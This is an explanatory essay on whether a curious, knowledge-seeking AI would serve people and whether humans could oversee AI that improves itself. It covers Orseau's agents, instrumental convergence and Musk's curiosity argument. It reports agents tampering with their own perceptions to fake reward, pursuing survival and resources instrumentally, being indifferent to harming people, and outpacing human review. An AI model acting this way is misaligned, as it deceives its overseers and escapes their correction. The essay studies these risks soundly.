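# Would a Knowledge-Seeking AI Serve Human Interests, and Could People Control One That Improves Itself?

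## What it means for an AI to seek knowledge and to improve itself

A knowledge-seeking AI is one whose ultimate aim is to learn about the world. Some people expect such a system to be good for humanity. Elon Musk, who founded xAI with the stated aim of understanding the universe, has argued that a curious AI would find people too interesting to harm. Others think it could do as much damage as an AI with any other goal. A second debate concerns AI that improves AI. Companies already use existing systems to do much of the work of building new ones, and researchers disagree about whether people could still steer the process if AI did nearly all of it.

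### Agents and their goals

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts, observes the result, and repeats this until it reaches a stopping point. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a large language model, the kind of text-predicting program behind chatbots, as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and a memory, but not when someone runs it once on its own. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends partly on the software around the model, which an engineer can change without changing the model.

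An agent's goals are harder to identify. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, offers an informal test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. The test doesn't involve feelings, and saying that an AI "wants" something need only mean that it passes the test.

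A final, or "terminal", goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the difference with a coffee-fetching robot in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even without a fear of death, the robot would get out of the way of a truck if it worked out that it couldn't deliver the coffee after being crushed. Survival is an instrumental goal for the robot, so it might sacrifice itself more readily than a person would if that were the surest way to deliver the coffee.

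### Three things that people call seeking knowledge

Most learning, like the robot's swerve, is a means to some other goal. An agent looks at a map because it has somewhere to go, and once it knows the way, it no longer needs the map.

An agent could also have learning as its final goal, in which case it is called a "knowledge-seeking agent." The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines knowledge seeking as the objective of maximizing information gain, which is roughly how much better the agent expects to become at predicting what it will observe. The everyday word for this is curiosity, in the sense of a drive to learn whether or not the learning is useful.

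Other systems answer questions without pursuing any goals. A language model that takes in a question, returns an answer and stops may contain a great deal of knowledge, but it doesn't seek more. Some researchers hope to get the benefits of a very knowledgeable AI from such systems, which would understand the world without acting in it.

An agent with a job to do, a knowledge-seeking agent and a bare model can look identical from the outside. Someone who asks about ocean currents might get the same correct paragraph from each. Afterwards, the agent with a job returns to it, the knowledge-seeking agent goes after the next thing it can't yet predict, and the bare model does nothing.

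### What a piece of information is worth

Decision theorists have an exact measure of how useful it is to learn something, called the value of information. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the result an agent can expect from its best decision with the information, minus the result it can expect from its best decision without it.

Suppose an agent runs a farm and must choose between two kinds of seed. The hardy seed yields 60 tonnes on any soil. The fussy seed yields 100 tonnes if the soil is alkaline and nothing if it is acid, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. The fussy seed therefore yields 50 tonnes on average, so without more information the agent plants the hardy seed.

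Now a laboratory offers a soil test that is always right. Half the time the result will be "alkaline", and the agent will plant the fussy seed and harvest 100 tonnes. Half the time it will be "acid", and the agent will fall back on the hardy seed and harvest 60. The average is 80 tonnes. The test is worth 20 tonnes, so the agent should buy it at any lower price and turn it down at any higher one. Less reliable tests are worth less:

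| What the agent learns before planting | Best plan | Expected harvest | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Plant the hardy seed | 60 tonnes | – |
| A soil test that is right 55% of the time | Plant the hardy seed whatever the result | 60 tonnes | 0 |
| A soil test that is right 80% of the time | Follow the test | 70 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| A soil test that is always right | Follow the test | 80 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
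| The exact number of pebbles in the field | Plant the hardy seed | 60 tonnes | 0 |

The 55% test gives the agent some information. If the result is "alkaline", the fussy seed's expected yield rises from 50 tonnes to 55. But that is still less than 60, so the agent plants the same seed as before and has wasted its money. The lecture notes for the University of Illinois engineering decisions course *ECE 307* give the general rules: information that leaves the decision unchanged is worth zero, the value of information is never negative, and perfect information sets the upper limit (here 20 tonnes).

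A perfect soil test settles one even-odds question, which is one bit of information. An exact count of the pebbles in a field could supply many bits, since the agent starts with hardly any idea of the number. A knowledge-seeking agent offered one or the other would choose the count, even though a farming agent should pay nothing for it.

For this arithmetic, Bostrom assumes that knowledge has no value for its own sake, although a knowledge-seeking agent values it that way. He also assumes that other agents cannot see into the agent's mind. A negotiator whose thoughts are visible may do better not knowing the most the boss would concede. Learning also uses resources, so an agent that learns only for practical ends may reach a point where more knowledge isn't worth having. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, cements itself there, and digests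 part of its brain.

Even an agent with a modest final goal, however, may always have a reason to learn more. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then repeatedly check that there really were 32. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but Bostrom points out that if checking had no downside and the agent had nothing better to do, it would keep checking and keep acquiring resources to check with.

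### Two theses about intelligence and goals

Much of the argument about knowledge-seeking AI rests on two claims from the same paper by Bostrom. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could have enormous skill of this kind and use all of it to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis counters the common hope that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is good and then do it. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that nobody could fully grasp without being motivated by them, because a machine might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

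This is a claim about which minds are possible. It doesn't imply that the AIs people actually build will have random goals, or that designers could easily give an AI the goal they have in mind. Armstrong, who defends the thesis, concedes that "taken literally" it is false, because an agent whose goal is to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down can't function at all. Apart from such cases, Armstrong thinks, the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity among the traits that nobody should assume a superintelligent machine will have. The thesis also allows for a brilliant machine that has learning as its only final goal and no concern for people, so anyone who expects a curious machine to be kind needs a further argument.

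Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent and better informed, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. Each would help an agent whether its goal was to calculate digits of pi or to make paperclips. The thesis is about what is likely across a wide range of goals and situations, and people who cite it often leave out its limits. An agent can have reason to survive without feeling an urge to, just as most people, in Bostrom's example, have reason to file their tax returns but few have a drive to do so. The thesis is also not enough to predict what a particular agent will do at a particular time, since a very intelligent one may find routes to its goals that nobody has thought of. An agent with weak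 technology, or with rivals as strong as itself, may not benefit from expanding. And the thesis covers knowledge only so far as knowledge is useful, so an agent with a reliable adviser might not bother to learn much. One of the main disputes is whether the thesis implies that a knowledge-seeking agent would be dangerous.

### Three meanings of self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument about machines that improve machines in a 1965 article, which Chalmers (2010) quotes and analyzes in *The Singularity*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

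Chalmers explains why this would be an explosion. A machine that is better than humans at designing machines can design one more intelligent than the best that humans could design. If humans designed the first machine, then it can design one more intelligent than itself, and similar reasoning applies to the next. The process continues only if each machine does what it is capable of, and Chalmers names some things that could stop it, including disasters, lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. Good also called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make.

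People now use "self-improvement" for at least three different things.

**Self-modification** means that an AI edits itself, and small versions of it exist. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system called the DGM in which agents propose changes to their own code, test the results, and keep the successful variants as starting points for more changes. A fixed, hand-written procedure generates the instructions for each change in the DGM, but the hyperagents that the paper introduces can rewrite that procedure too. Self-modification doesn't always lead to improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a three-level scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose bottom level includes computer viruses that alter their own code without necessarily performing any better. At the middle level, a system improves within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns.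 Only a system at the top level gets better at improving itself, and the paper finds no deployed system that has convincingly done so.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term recursive self-improvement to mean an AI designing and developing its successor fully autonomously. The company, which makes the Claude models, wrote in mid-2026 that "we are not there yet". For the machine, designing a successor could be very different from modifying itself. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that a "selfish" machine might not wish to design its own much better replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

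**AI already speeds up human researchers.** By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, while people still chose most of the goals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to AI that contributes to faster AI research, a much looser standard than requiring a machine to build its successor alone. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

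*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the feedback Good described can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, humans, automated tests and computers, so no single program has to rewrite itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions what the "self" in self-improvement is. Each loop needs an automatic signal to stand in for human judgement, and Salvaggio argues that without fresh input a closed loop degenerates, like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker. This is a serious worry about an AI that designs its successors unaided, but much less of one about AI that speeds up human researchers, who can supply the judgement.

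### Oversight

Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, where a failure at any point can be enough for people to lose control. They define control more broadly than oversight, as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. People could lose that ability through disruption alone, without any AI taking control.

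The mathematician Norbert Wiener explained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) why an off switch is not enough by itself. He compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't reliably sense where their limbs are. The patient is strong enough to stand but falls over anyway. Similarly, people may be able to turn a machine off but not realize that they should until it is too late.

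The role people still play in this loop varies considerably. Chen and colleagues distinguish systems in which a person reviews each change, systems in which an automatic signal drives the changes and people audit the outcome, and closed loops in which nobody reviews anything. Nearly all the work they survey keeps a person somewhere in the process. That is only mildly reassuring because, as they note, outsiders can observe the most advanced practice only through what the leading companies choose to publish. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck there, which suggests that people may struggle to see and judge what an AI is changing well before they have trouble shutting it down.

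Whether a knowledge-seeking AI serves human interests depends partly on whether people can control it. While oversight works, people can get the AI's goal somewhat wrong, because they can notice when its learning hurts someone and change it. Once they can't, the original goal has to be right. Wiener wrote that if a machine is too fast to interfere with, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". "Learn as much as you can" sounds like a harmless purpose, and it may well be one in a system that people can correct. But if the system builds its own successors faster than anyone can check them, people would have to live with whatever that purpose turned out to mean.

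## The theory of agents that seek only knowledge

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau and a few collaborators developed most of the mathematical theory of knowledge-seeking agents between 2011 and 2013. Orseau wants such an agent mainly because nobody, including the agent, can fake knowledge. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Muehlhauser asked why a machine that works for rewards might cheat while one that works for knowledge would not. Orseau answered that a machine can get rewards by tampering with whatever hands them out. But it can't plant new knowledge in its surroundings, because it already knows anything it could plant, so it has to deal with the real world to learn something.

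This is a serious advantage. AI designers constantly worry that a system will find a way to score well without doing what they intended, and this goal seems to rule out the most obvious way. Orseau thought it might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

A knowledge-seeking agent also avoids a familiar dilemma in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to get more of them. Such a program must keep choosing between collecting the rewards it knows about and looking for better ones. A knowledge-seeking agent does not face this choice because exploration is its whole task. It also does not need anyone to define the rewards. For this reason, Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describes it as completely autonomous, whereas a reward-seeking agent depends on a "teacher" to set its tasks.

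### How the agent works

Orseau started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a maximally intelligent reward-seeking agent, and replaced the goal of reward with the goal of knowledge. The agent treats each possible world as a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs its observations. It starts by giving every such program a weight, which is how likely it thinks that program is to be the real world. In the standard version, the weight halves with each extra bit of program length, so simple worlds count for much more than complicated ones.

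The agent then acts, makes an observation, and throws out every program that would have produced a different observation. The rest keep their weight. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis with working demonstrations of these agents, compares this process to the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation.

Call the history of actions and observations so far *h*, and the total weight of the programs that fit it ρ(h). As the agent refutes programs, ρ(h) falls. The 2011 agent has the utility function

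u(h) = −ρ(h)

where "utility" is just the score that the agent tries to make as high as possible. Since the score is minus the surviving weight, the agent does best by refuting as much as it can.

Suppose there are only four possible worlds, A, B, C and D, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the agent can press one of two buttons. The left button rings a bell only in worlds A and B, and the right button rings it only in world A.

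| Button | If the bell rings | If it stays silent | Expected surviving weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3/4 survives (chance 3/4) | 1/4 survives (chance 1/4) | 0.625 |
| Right | 1/2 survives (chance 1/2) | 1/2 survives (chance 1/2) | 0.5 |

The agent presses the right button because the best experiment is the one whose result it is least able to predict. The left button might have refuted three quarters of the weight, but it would probably have refuted only a quarter.

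A real choice would involve long sequences of actions, so the agent needs a rule for comparing knowledge gained now with knowledge gained later. Orseau and Mark Ring gave it a fixed horizon. At each step, the agent counts only the utility it expects exactly *m* steps ahead. If *m* is 1,000, an agent at step 1 plans for what it will know at step 1,001, and an agent at step 2 plans for step 1,002. It gets no bonus for learning something early, so it would spend 900 steps crossing an empty desert if the far side offered enough to learn in the remaining 100.

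No computer could run this agent exactly, since it would have to consider every possible program. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that, with a finite horizon, an ordinary computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on a nearly optimal choice, but nobody could tell when it had settled. The agent is therefore a way to study what a perfect knowledge seeker would do, rather than a design engineers could build as it stands.

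### Four agents and a delusion box

The best-known argument for the knowledge seeker comes from a comparison that Ring and Orseau made in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They began with an ordinary design problem. A robot rewarded for moving forward without hitting anything will soon learn to drive in circles. A more intelligent machine would have more shortcuts, including interfering with its own senses.

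Ring and Orseau represented this with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent. On each turn the agent sends an action to the real world and a small program to the box. The box runs the program on the real observation and shows the agent the output. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other, such as one that shows a blank screen or a film of the agent winning a prize. Ring and Orseau then asked which of four agents that differ only in their utility functions and horizons would use the box.

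The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It can therefore program the box to report a reward of 1 forever. Whether it does so depends on how confident it is that the box exists. Let P be that probability, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. If it tries the box, it can expect at least P, even if it gets nothing at all when there turns out to be no box. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most Pr + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. So it will use the box once

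P > Pr + (1 − P), or equivalently P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. An agent that already earns 0.9 might wait until it is 91% sure, while one that earns nothing needs to be only 50% sure. These thresholds are upper limits because the comparison favors leaving the box alone, so the agent might switch much earlier.

Aslanides built a small version of this. A reward-seeking agent that could plan six steps ahead searched a maze for a tile that dispensed rewards. When it came within six steps of a special tile that would alter its perceptions, it gave up the search and went straight to that tile. From then on it perceived the maximum reward whatever it did, so it had no more reason to do anything useful. Researchers call this behavior wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centers of their brains through a wire.

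The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, even if the box produced those observations. Each step of delay halves the value of that utility. Suppose the goal would take ten steps to reach in the real world, but the box could display a convincing sequence of observations in four. Saving six steps makes the utility 64 times as valuable, so the box is worth using if the agent thinks there is more than a 1 in 64 chance that the box exists.

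The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Sooner or later it becomes confident that it has a delusion box, which takes fewer mistakes than learning how the rest of the world works. It then programs the box to show something perfectly predictable and never makes another mistake. An AI that predicts its observations well can sound a lot like one that understands the world, but it might prefer to look at a blank wall. The prediction seeker also stops seeing the real world, as the goal seeker does, because both replace their observations. The reward seeker has to falsify only its reward and can still see everything else.

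A knowledge-seeking agent might use the delusion box now and then, but it won't keep using it, because the box stops it from learning which world it is in. Suppose the agent programs the box to show an endless film. Every possible world that contains a delusion box then implies the same observations, so watching the film can't refute any of them. The surviving weight can never drop below the combined weight of those worlds. To reduce it further, the agent has to let real observations through and find out which of those worlds it is in.

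Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited for building artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. They reached the same conclusion in the second half of their paper, where the environment can also rewrite the agents' code.

Ring and Orseau present "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. Their argument about the knowledge seeker strictly covers only an idealized agent that already knows which world it is in and chooses its actions accordingly. They expect an agent that has to learn to end up behaving the same way, which is plausible.

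The other complaint in *Model-based Utility Functions* seems more important. The knowledge seeker avoids the box because its goal is very specialized, and most people want an AI for something else. A hospital can't stop its scheduling system from cheating by giving it the goal of learning about the universe instead. Later work, such as *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), addresses the harder case of agents with other goals. That paper keeps the delusion box, defined as a function that turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes, but applies it to agents that learn what to value from their rewards.

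The argument itself also has a gap. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the knowledge seeker's good behavior may depend on the box being unable to produce random observations. The agent knows what the box will show if it can write only deterministic programs for it, but if the box contained something like a perfect die, the agent could fill its view with observations it couldn't predict.

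### The agent that couldn't stop watching static

Orseau had already found this problem. In the interview with Muehlhauser, he said that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic worlds, where the same actions always lead to the same observations. In a world with randomness, it may treat noise as information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He added that one could well call this self-delusion, a significant concession because the agent's main advantage was supposed to be its resistance to self-delusion.

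The agent is fooled by the screen because it assumes that every world is deterministic, so it cannot represent the possibility that the screen is random. Instead, it considers a huge number of programs, each with a particular pattern of static written into it in advance. Each new flicker refutes about half of them. By its own measure the agent is learning very quickly, and it will never run out of programs to refute.

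Giving the agent hypotheses that allow for chance doesn't help if its utility still depends on how improbable its observations are. Aslanides compares two such agents, Square and Shannon. Square has essentially the 2011 utility. It is named for its expected score, which is minus the sum of the squared probabilities. In the button example, that sum is (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 0.625. Shannon scores an observation by its surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability. An observation with a one in a thousand chance is worth about 10 bits to Shannon, and a one in a million observation about 20, with no upper limit. Both agents explore well in a deterministic world, where they can fail to predict something only because they don't yet know how the world works, but in a noisy world they can't tell whether they failed because of ignorance or chance.

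In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) repaired the design by replacing surprise with information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs. They called the new agent KL-KSA. KSA stands for knowledge-seeking agent, and KL for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

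A room with a lever and a screen illustrates the difference. The agent has two hypotheses, which it thinks are equally likely. Either the lever turns on a lamp or it does nothing. Both hypotheses include the fact that the screen shows black or white at random, with even odds.

If the agent pulls the lever, it gives even odds to the lamp coming on, so either result carries 1 bit of surprise. The agent then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

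new weight = old weight × (probability of the result on that hypothesis ÷ overall probability of the result).

If the lamp comes on, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 ÷ 0.5) = 1. The agent was completely unsure and is now certain, so it has gained 1 bit of information. If it looks at the screen instead and sees white, it is just as surprised, because white also had a probability of one half. But the probability of the first hypothesis stays at 0.5 × (0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0.5, so the information gain is zero.

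Most real experiments are somewhere in between. Suppose the lever is unreliable, so that the lamp comes on 90% of the time if the two are connected and 10% if they aren't.

| What the agent does | Expected surprise | Beliefs afterwards | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls a reliable lever | 1 bit | 100% and 0% | 1 bit |
| Pulls an unreliable lever | 1 bit | 90% and 10% | 0.53 bits |
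| Watches the random screen | 1 bit | 50% and 50% | 0 bits |
| Pulls the reliable lever again | 0 bits | 100% and 0% | 0 bits |

An agent that seeks surprise has no preference among the first three. After pulling the reliable lever once, it will turn to the screen and keep watching it, because the screen provides another bit of surprise every time and the lever no longer provides any. The 2013 agent, KL-KSA, pulls the lever and has no reason to look at the screen. In general, expected surprise is the sum of expected information gain and noise, and KL-KSA values only the information gain.

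Written out, the information gain that the agent expects from an action is

Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

where ν is a hypothesis, w(ν) is its weight, and ξ is the agent's overall prediction, which averages the predictions of all the hypotheses. The formula measures how much the individual hypotheses disagree with the average. The agent goes wherever its hypotheses disagree most. If they all agree that something is random, there is no disagreement to settle, however wild the static looks.

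Researchers measure the gain from a single observation in two ways. Aslanides uses the fall in the agent's uncertainty, while *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones. The two measures can give different results. If a doctor is 90% sure of a diagnosis and a test result brings this down to 50%, the doctor's uncertainty rises by about half a bit, so the gain is negative on the first measure. On the second, the doctor has gained about 0.74 bits, which seems closer to what people mean by learning something. But the two measures are always equal when averaged over all the results the test might have, so an agent would choose the same experiments with either one.

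The idea of seeking information gain is older than Orseau's work. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) credits it to both Storck and colleagues in 1995 and the 2013 paper. In *Planning to Be Surprised* (2011), Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber derived an optimal way to explore in a broad class of environments. Orseau and colleagues added an agent that could apply the idea to any world that a computer could simulate, including worlds that involve chance.

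### Small experiments, and the noisy TV

KL-KSA behaved as Orseau and colleagues expected in their toy experiments. Aslanides tested it against the two surprise seekers, Square and Shannon, in a 10-by-10 maze, averaging over 50 runs. A tile next to the starting point produced random observations from a set so large that each one was less likely than anything else the agent expected to find. Square and Shannon stopped at the tile and never explored the maze, while KL-KSA ignored the tile and explored.

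Aslanides, Leike and Hutter followed this up in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) with mazes containing a dispenser that paid out rewards at random, three times in four. In one set of runs, the agents knew the layout of the maze and had to learn only where the dispenser was. Once they found it, there was nothing left to learn. Square and Shannon stayed at the dispenser because its payouts were unpredictable, while KL-KSA wandered aimlessly because no action had any value to it anymore.

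When the agents also had to learn the layout, KL-KSA did much better than the others. In one run it found the dispenser early but kept exploring, whereas a reward seeker would have stayed beside it. By step 440 KL-KSA had explored more than 90% of the maze, and even then it kept revisiting old tiles to refine its estimate of how likely each one was to give a reward.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on what its designer lets it be uncertain about. If it has only one question, it will answer it and then act aimlessly. A hundred questions will keep it busy for a long time, and an AI curious about the whole universe would presumably stay busy too.

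The mazes also show how far these agents were from practical use. A 6-by-6 maze in which each tile is either empty or a wall has about 70 billion possible layouts. That was too many for the researchers to list in memory, so their agent had to treat each tile as a separate question. Planning also took a lot of computation. In Aslanides's simpler model, KL-KSA's running time grew with the square of the number of hypotheses.

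Engineers working on larger systems ran into the same problem with noise. When rewards are rare, a learning program may wander for a long time without finding one, so researchers gave programs a bonus for "curiosity". The bonus was often the size of the program's prediction error, to steer it toward things it couldn't yet predict. This helped until the program met something it could never learn to predict. The standard illustration, known as the "noisy TV" problem, is a television showing random images, perhaps with a remote control that lets the program change the channel. Each new image produces another error and another bonus, so the program keeps watching.

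*How to Stay Curious While Avoiding Noisy TVs Using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) proposed a fix similar to the 2013 repair. The program predicts both the next observation and how variable it will be, and gets a smaller bonus where it expects a lot of variation. This is meant to separate uncertainty that more experience would reduce from uncertainty that will always remain. The programs escaped noise traps in a range of simulated environments. Researchers haven't fully solved the problem, and in 2025 *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposed monitoring a program's learning progress instead.

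These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. They involved small programs in mazes and simulations, so they provide little direct evidence about agents built on large language models. They do show that "curiosity" can refer to several different goals, which lead to similar behavior until an agent encounters a source of noise, so anyone who proposes to build a curious AI should specify which goal they mean.

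They should also say whether curiosity is to be the final goal, which it wasn't in most of this research. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, treat information as a means to reward and ask which bits are worth acquiring, much as the farmer did with the soil test. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter also analyze, seeks reward most of the time, but behaves like KL-KSA for a while whenever the information it could gain by exploring exceeds a threshold. This corrects a defect in AIXI, which can stop exploring too early. But because BayesExp still seeks reward, it could gain from a delusion box, and so it loses the advantage that Orseau cared about most.

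### What Orseau and colleagues proved

Orseau proved that in deterministic worlds, and with certain kinds of horizon, the 2011 agent eventually becomes as good at seeking knowledge as an agent that knew the truth from the start.

Orseau and colleagues proved more impressive results in 2013. They showed that KL-KSA eventually learns its world well enough to predict the results even of actions it never takes. Someone who has only ever turned left at a junction might predict their own future perfectly without knowing what is on the right, whereas KL-KSA eventually knows about both directions. They also proved that it doesn't count noise as information and that it avoids traps it could never escape. Orseau remarked to Muehlhauser that a trap would make the future very easy to predict, so an agent whose only goal was to predict everything might jump into one. KL-KSA avoids traps because it assigns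 no value to a place where there is nothing more to learn.

These results require the true world to be among the hypotheses that the agent starts with. Some hypotheses are also impossible to refute in time. Aslanides gives the example of a theory that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which fits every observation anyone could make before then. The theorems cover where the agent ends up, but don't limit how long it takes or what it does to its surroundings on the way. Separate theorems on the danger of exploration deal with those effects on its surroundings.

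Ring and Orseau wrote that the knowledge-seeking agent "behaves in accordance with its design", which the other three agents fail to do when given a delusion box. But a machine can do what it was designed to do and still be terrible for everyone else, and nothing in this design mentions people. Neither Ring and Orseau's paper nor the interview discusses what such an agent might do to them. Orseau worried instead about machines that fool themselves and so never do their task.

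The utility function depends only on the agent's hypotheses and their weights. People affect it only as parts of the world that the agent may be uncertain about, just as volcanoes and bacteria do. Suppose the agent could answer a question about a poison either by analyzing old hospital records or by putting the poison in a city's water supply. If it would learn equally much from both, now and later, it would have no preference between them.

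## The case that a curious AI would protect people

Elon Musk's argument for xAI is that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to keep people around because it could learn so much from them alive. A knowledge-seeking agent would have no reason to spare a city if it could learn as much from poisoning it as from reading hospital records. Musk is, in effect, arguing that an AI would almost never find two such options equally informative.

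### Curiosity instead of morality

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause the development of advanced AI if he could. Since that didn't seem realistic, he would try to "grow an AI in a good way" by making it as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He thought such an AI would be on our side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity," as quoted in NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*.

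In a second talk that week, Musk said that humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). According to Readwise's transcript of the talk, he said he was a huge fan of Mars but found it much duller than an Earth with humans on it.

Musk objects to the obvious alternative, giving an AI good morals, because somebody would have to decide whose morals to use. He also worries that if you program a particular morality into an AI, something could invert it and produce the opposite. He calls this the Waluigi problem, after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi. Curiosity is attractive because it seems to avoid the dispute over values. People who disagree about euthanasia might still agree that it would be good to know what dark energy is.

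Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes Musk calling this idea "the best thing I can come up with" for AI safety, and he didn't present it as a proof.

### What would have to be true

The argument needs at least four premises:

1. The AI's final goal really is to understand the universe.
2. It finds people interesting, in the sense that it can learn a lot from them.
3. It learns more by keeping people alive than it would by using the same resources for something else.
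4. An AI that keeps people alive for this reason also leaves them well off.

A curious AI would plausibly find people interesting, because they are harder to predict than objects like rocks. Even an AI that knew all of physics could have trouble guessing what novels people will write next year.

But being more interesting than rocks isn't enough to protect people. In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Musk that people may be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that the AI would gain very little, because getting rid of humanity would make room for only a tiny number of extra robots, much like the ones it already had, and the AI would never find out how humanity would have developed.

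Musk's best argument is that an AI would give up very little by leaving people alone. Earth catches only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that had spread through the solar system could spare the whole planet and still have almost all of the Sun's energy. It would only have to value people more than that last half-billionth of its energy supply, even if it found other things more interesting. Patel replied that the AI could build a million different kinds of robot, which answers Musk's point about identical copies but not his point about energy. The energy argument is much weaker for an AI that is still confined to Earth and needs the same land and electricity as everyone else.

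Musk pointed to chimpanzees to show that a superior intelligence might treat an inferior one decently. Humans could exterminate them but have set up protected zones instead. Patel asked whether that was the best people could hope for. Musk said he thought Grok, xAI's chatbot, would care about expanding human civilization, and that the good outcome would probably resemble Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live comfortably alongside far more intelligent machines. That would be much better than a reserve, but curiosity alone isn't enough to bring it about, since researchers can be fascinated by animals they keep in cages. Shin cites a darker example from science fiction, a computer that keeps its last five humans alive in order to torture them.

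### How the argument has changed

By 2026 Musk had added several steps to the argument. He told Patel that nobody can understand the universe without existing, so an AI with this goal would want intelligence to survive and spread. He also thought understanding requires consciousness, so the AI would want more consciousness, and more kinds of it. And it would be curious about where humanity is going, so it would want humanity to continue.

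Only the last step, which is the original 2023 argument, gives an AI a reason to keep humans. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk expects AI to be both conscious and more intelligent than people, so AI could meet the other requirements without them.

Other additions do protect people, but they aren't really about curiosity. Musk told Patel that he would remind Grok that humanity is its "daddy" and that it should expand human consciousness. Quotewise, a collection of quotations, has a version in which AI should care about truth, which will keep it sane; curiosity, which will make it foster humanity; and beauty, which will make the future great. This is more appealing than curiosity alone, but it brings back the question Musk wanted to avoid, because people disagree about beauty at least as much as about morality. And if xAI can tell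 Grok to value human consciousness, it's hard to see why it shouldn't also tell Grok not to hurt anyone.

Musk's separate argument about truth is that people shouldn't force an AI to lie or to believe contradictions, because doing so can make it go wrong. His favorite example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to their destination and also to keep the purpose of the trip from them, so it concludes that it should deliver them dead.

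Patel wasn't convinced that this would make an AI safe, because Soviet and Nazi physicists had to be rigorous about physics and still worked for terrible governments. Musk replied that people who can't escape a system will do their physics inside it, which tends to support Patel's point. An AI can be excellent at finding the truth and still not tell anyone. Musk also said that you can't fool physics, and Patel answered that you can fool the people who check the work.

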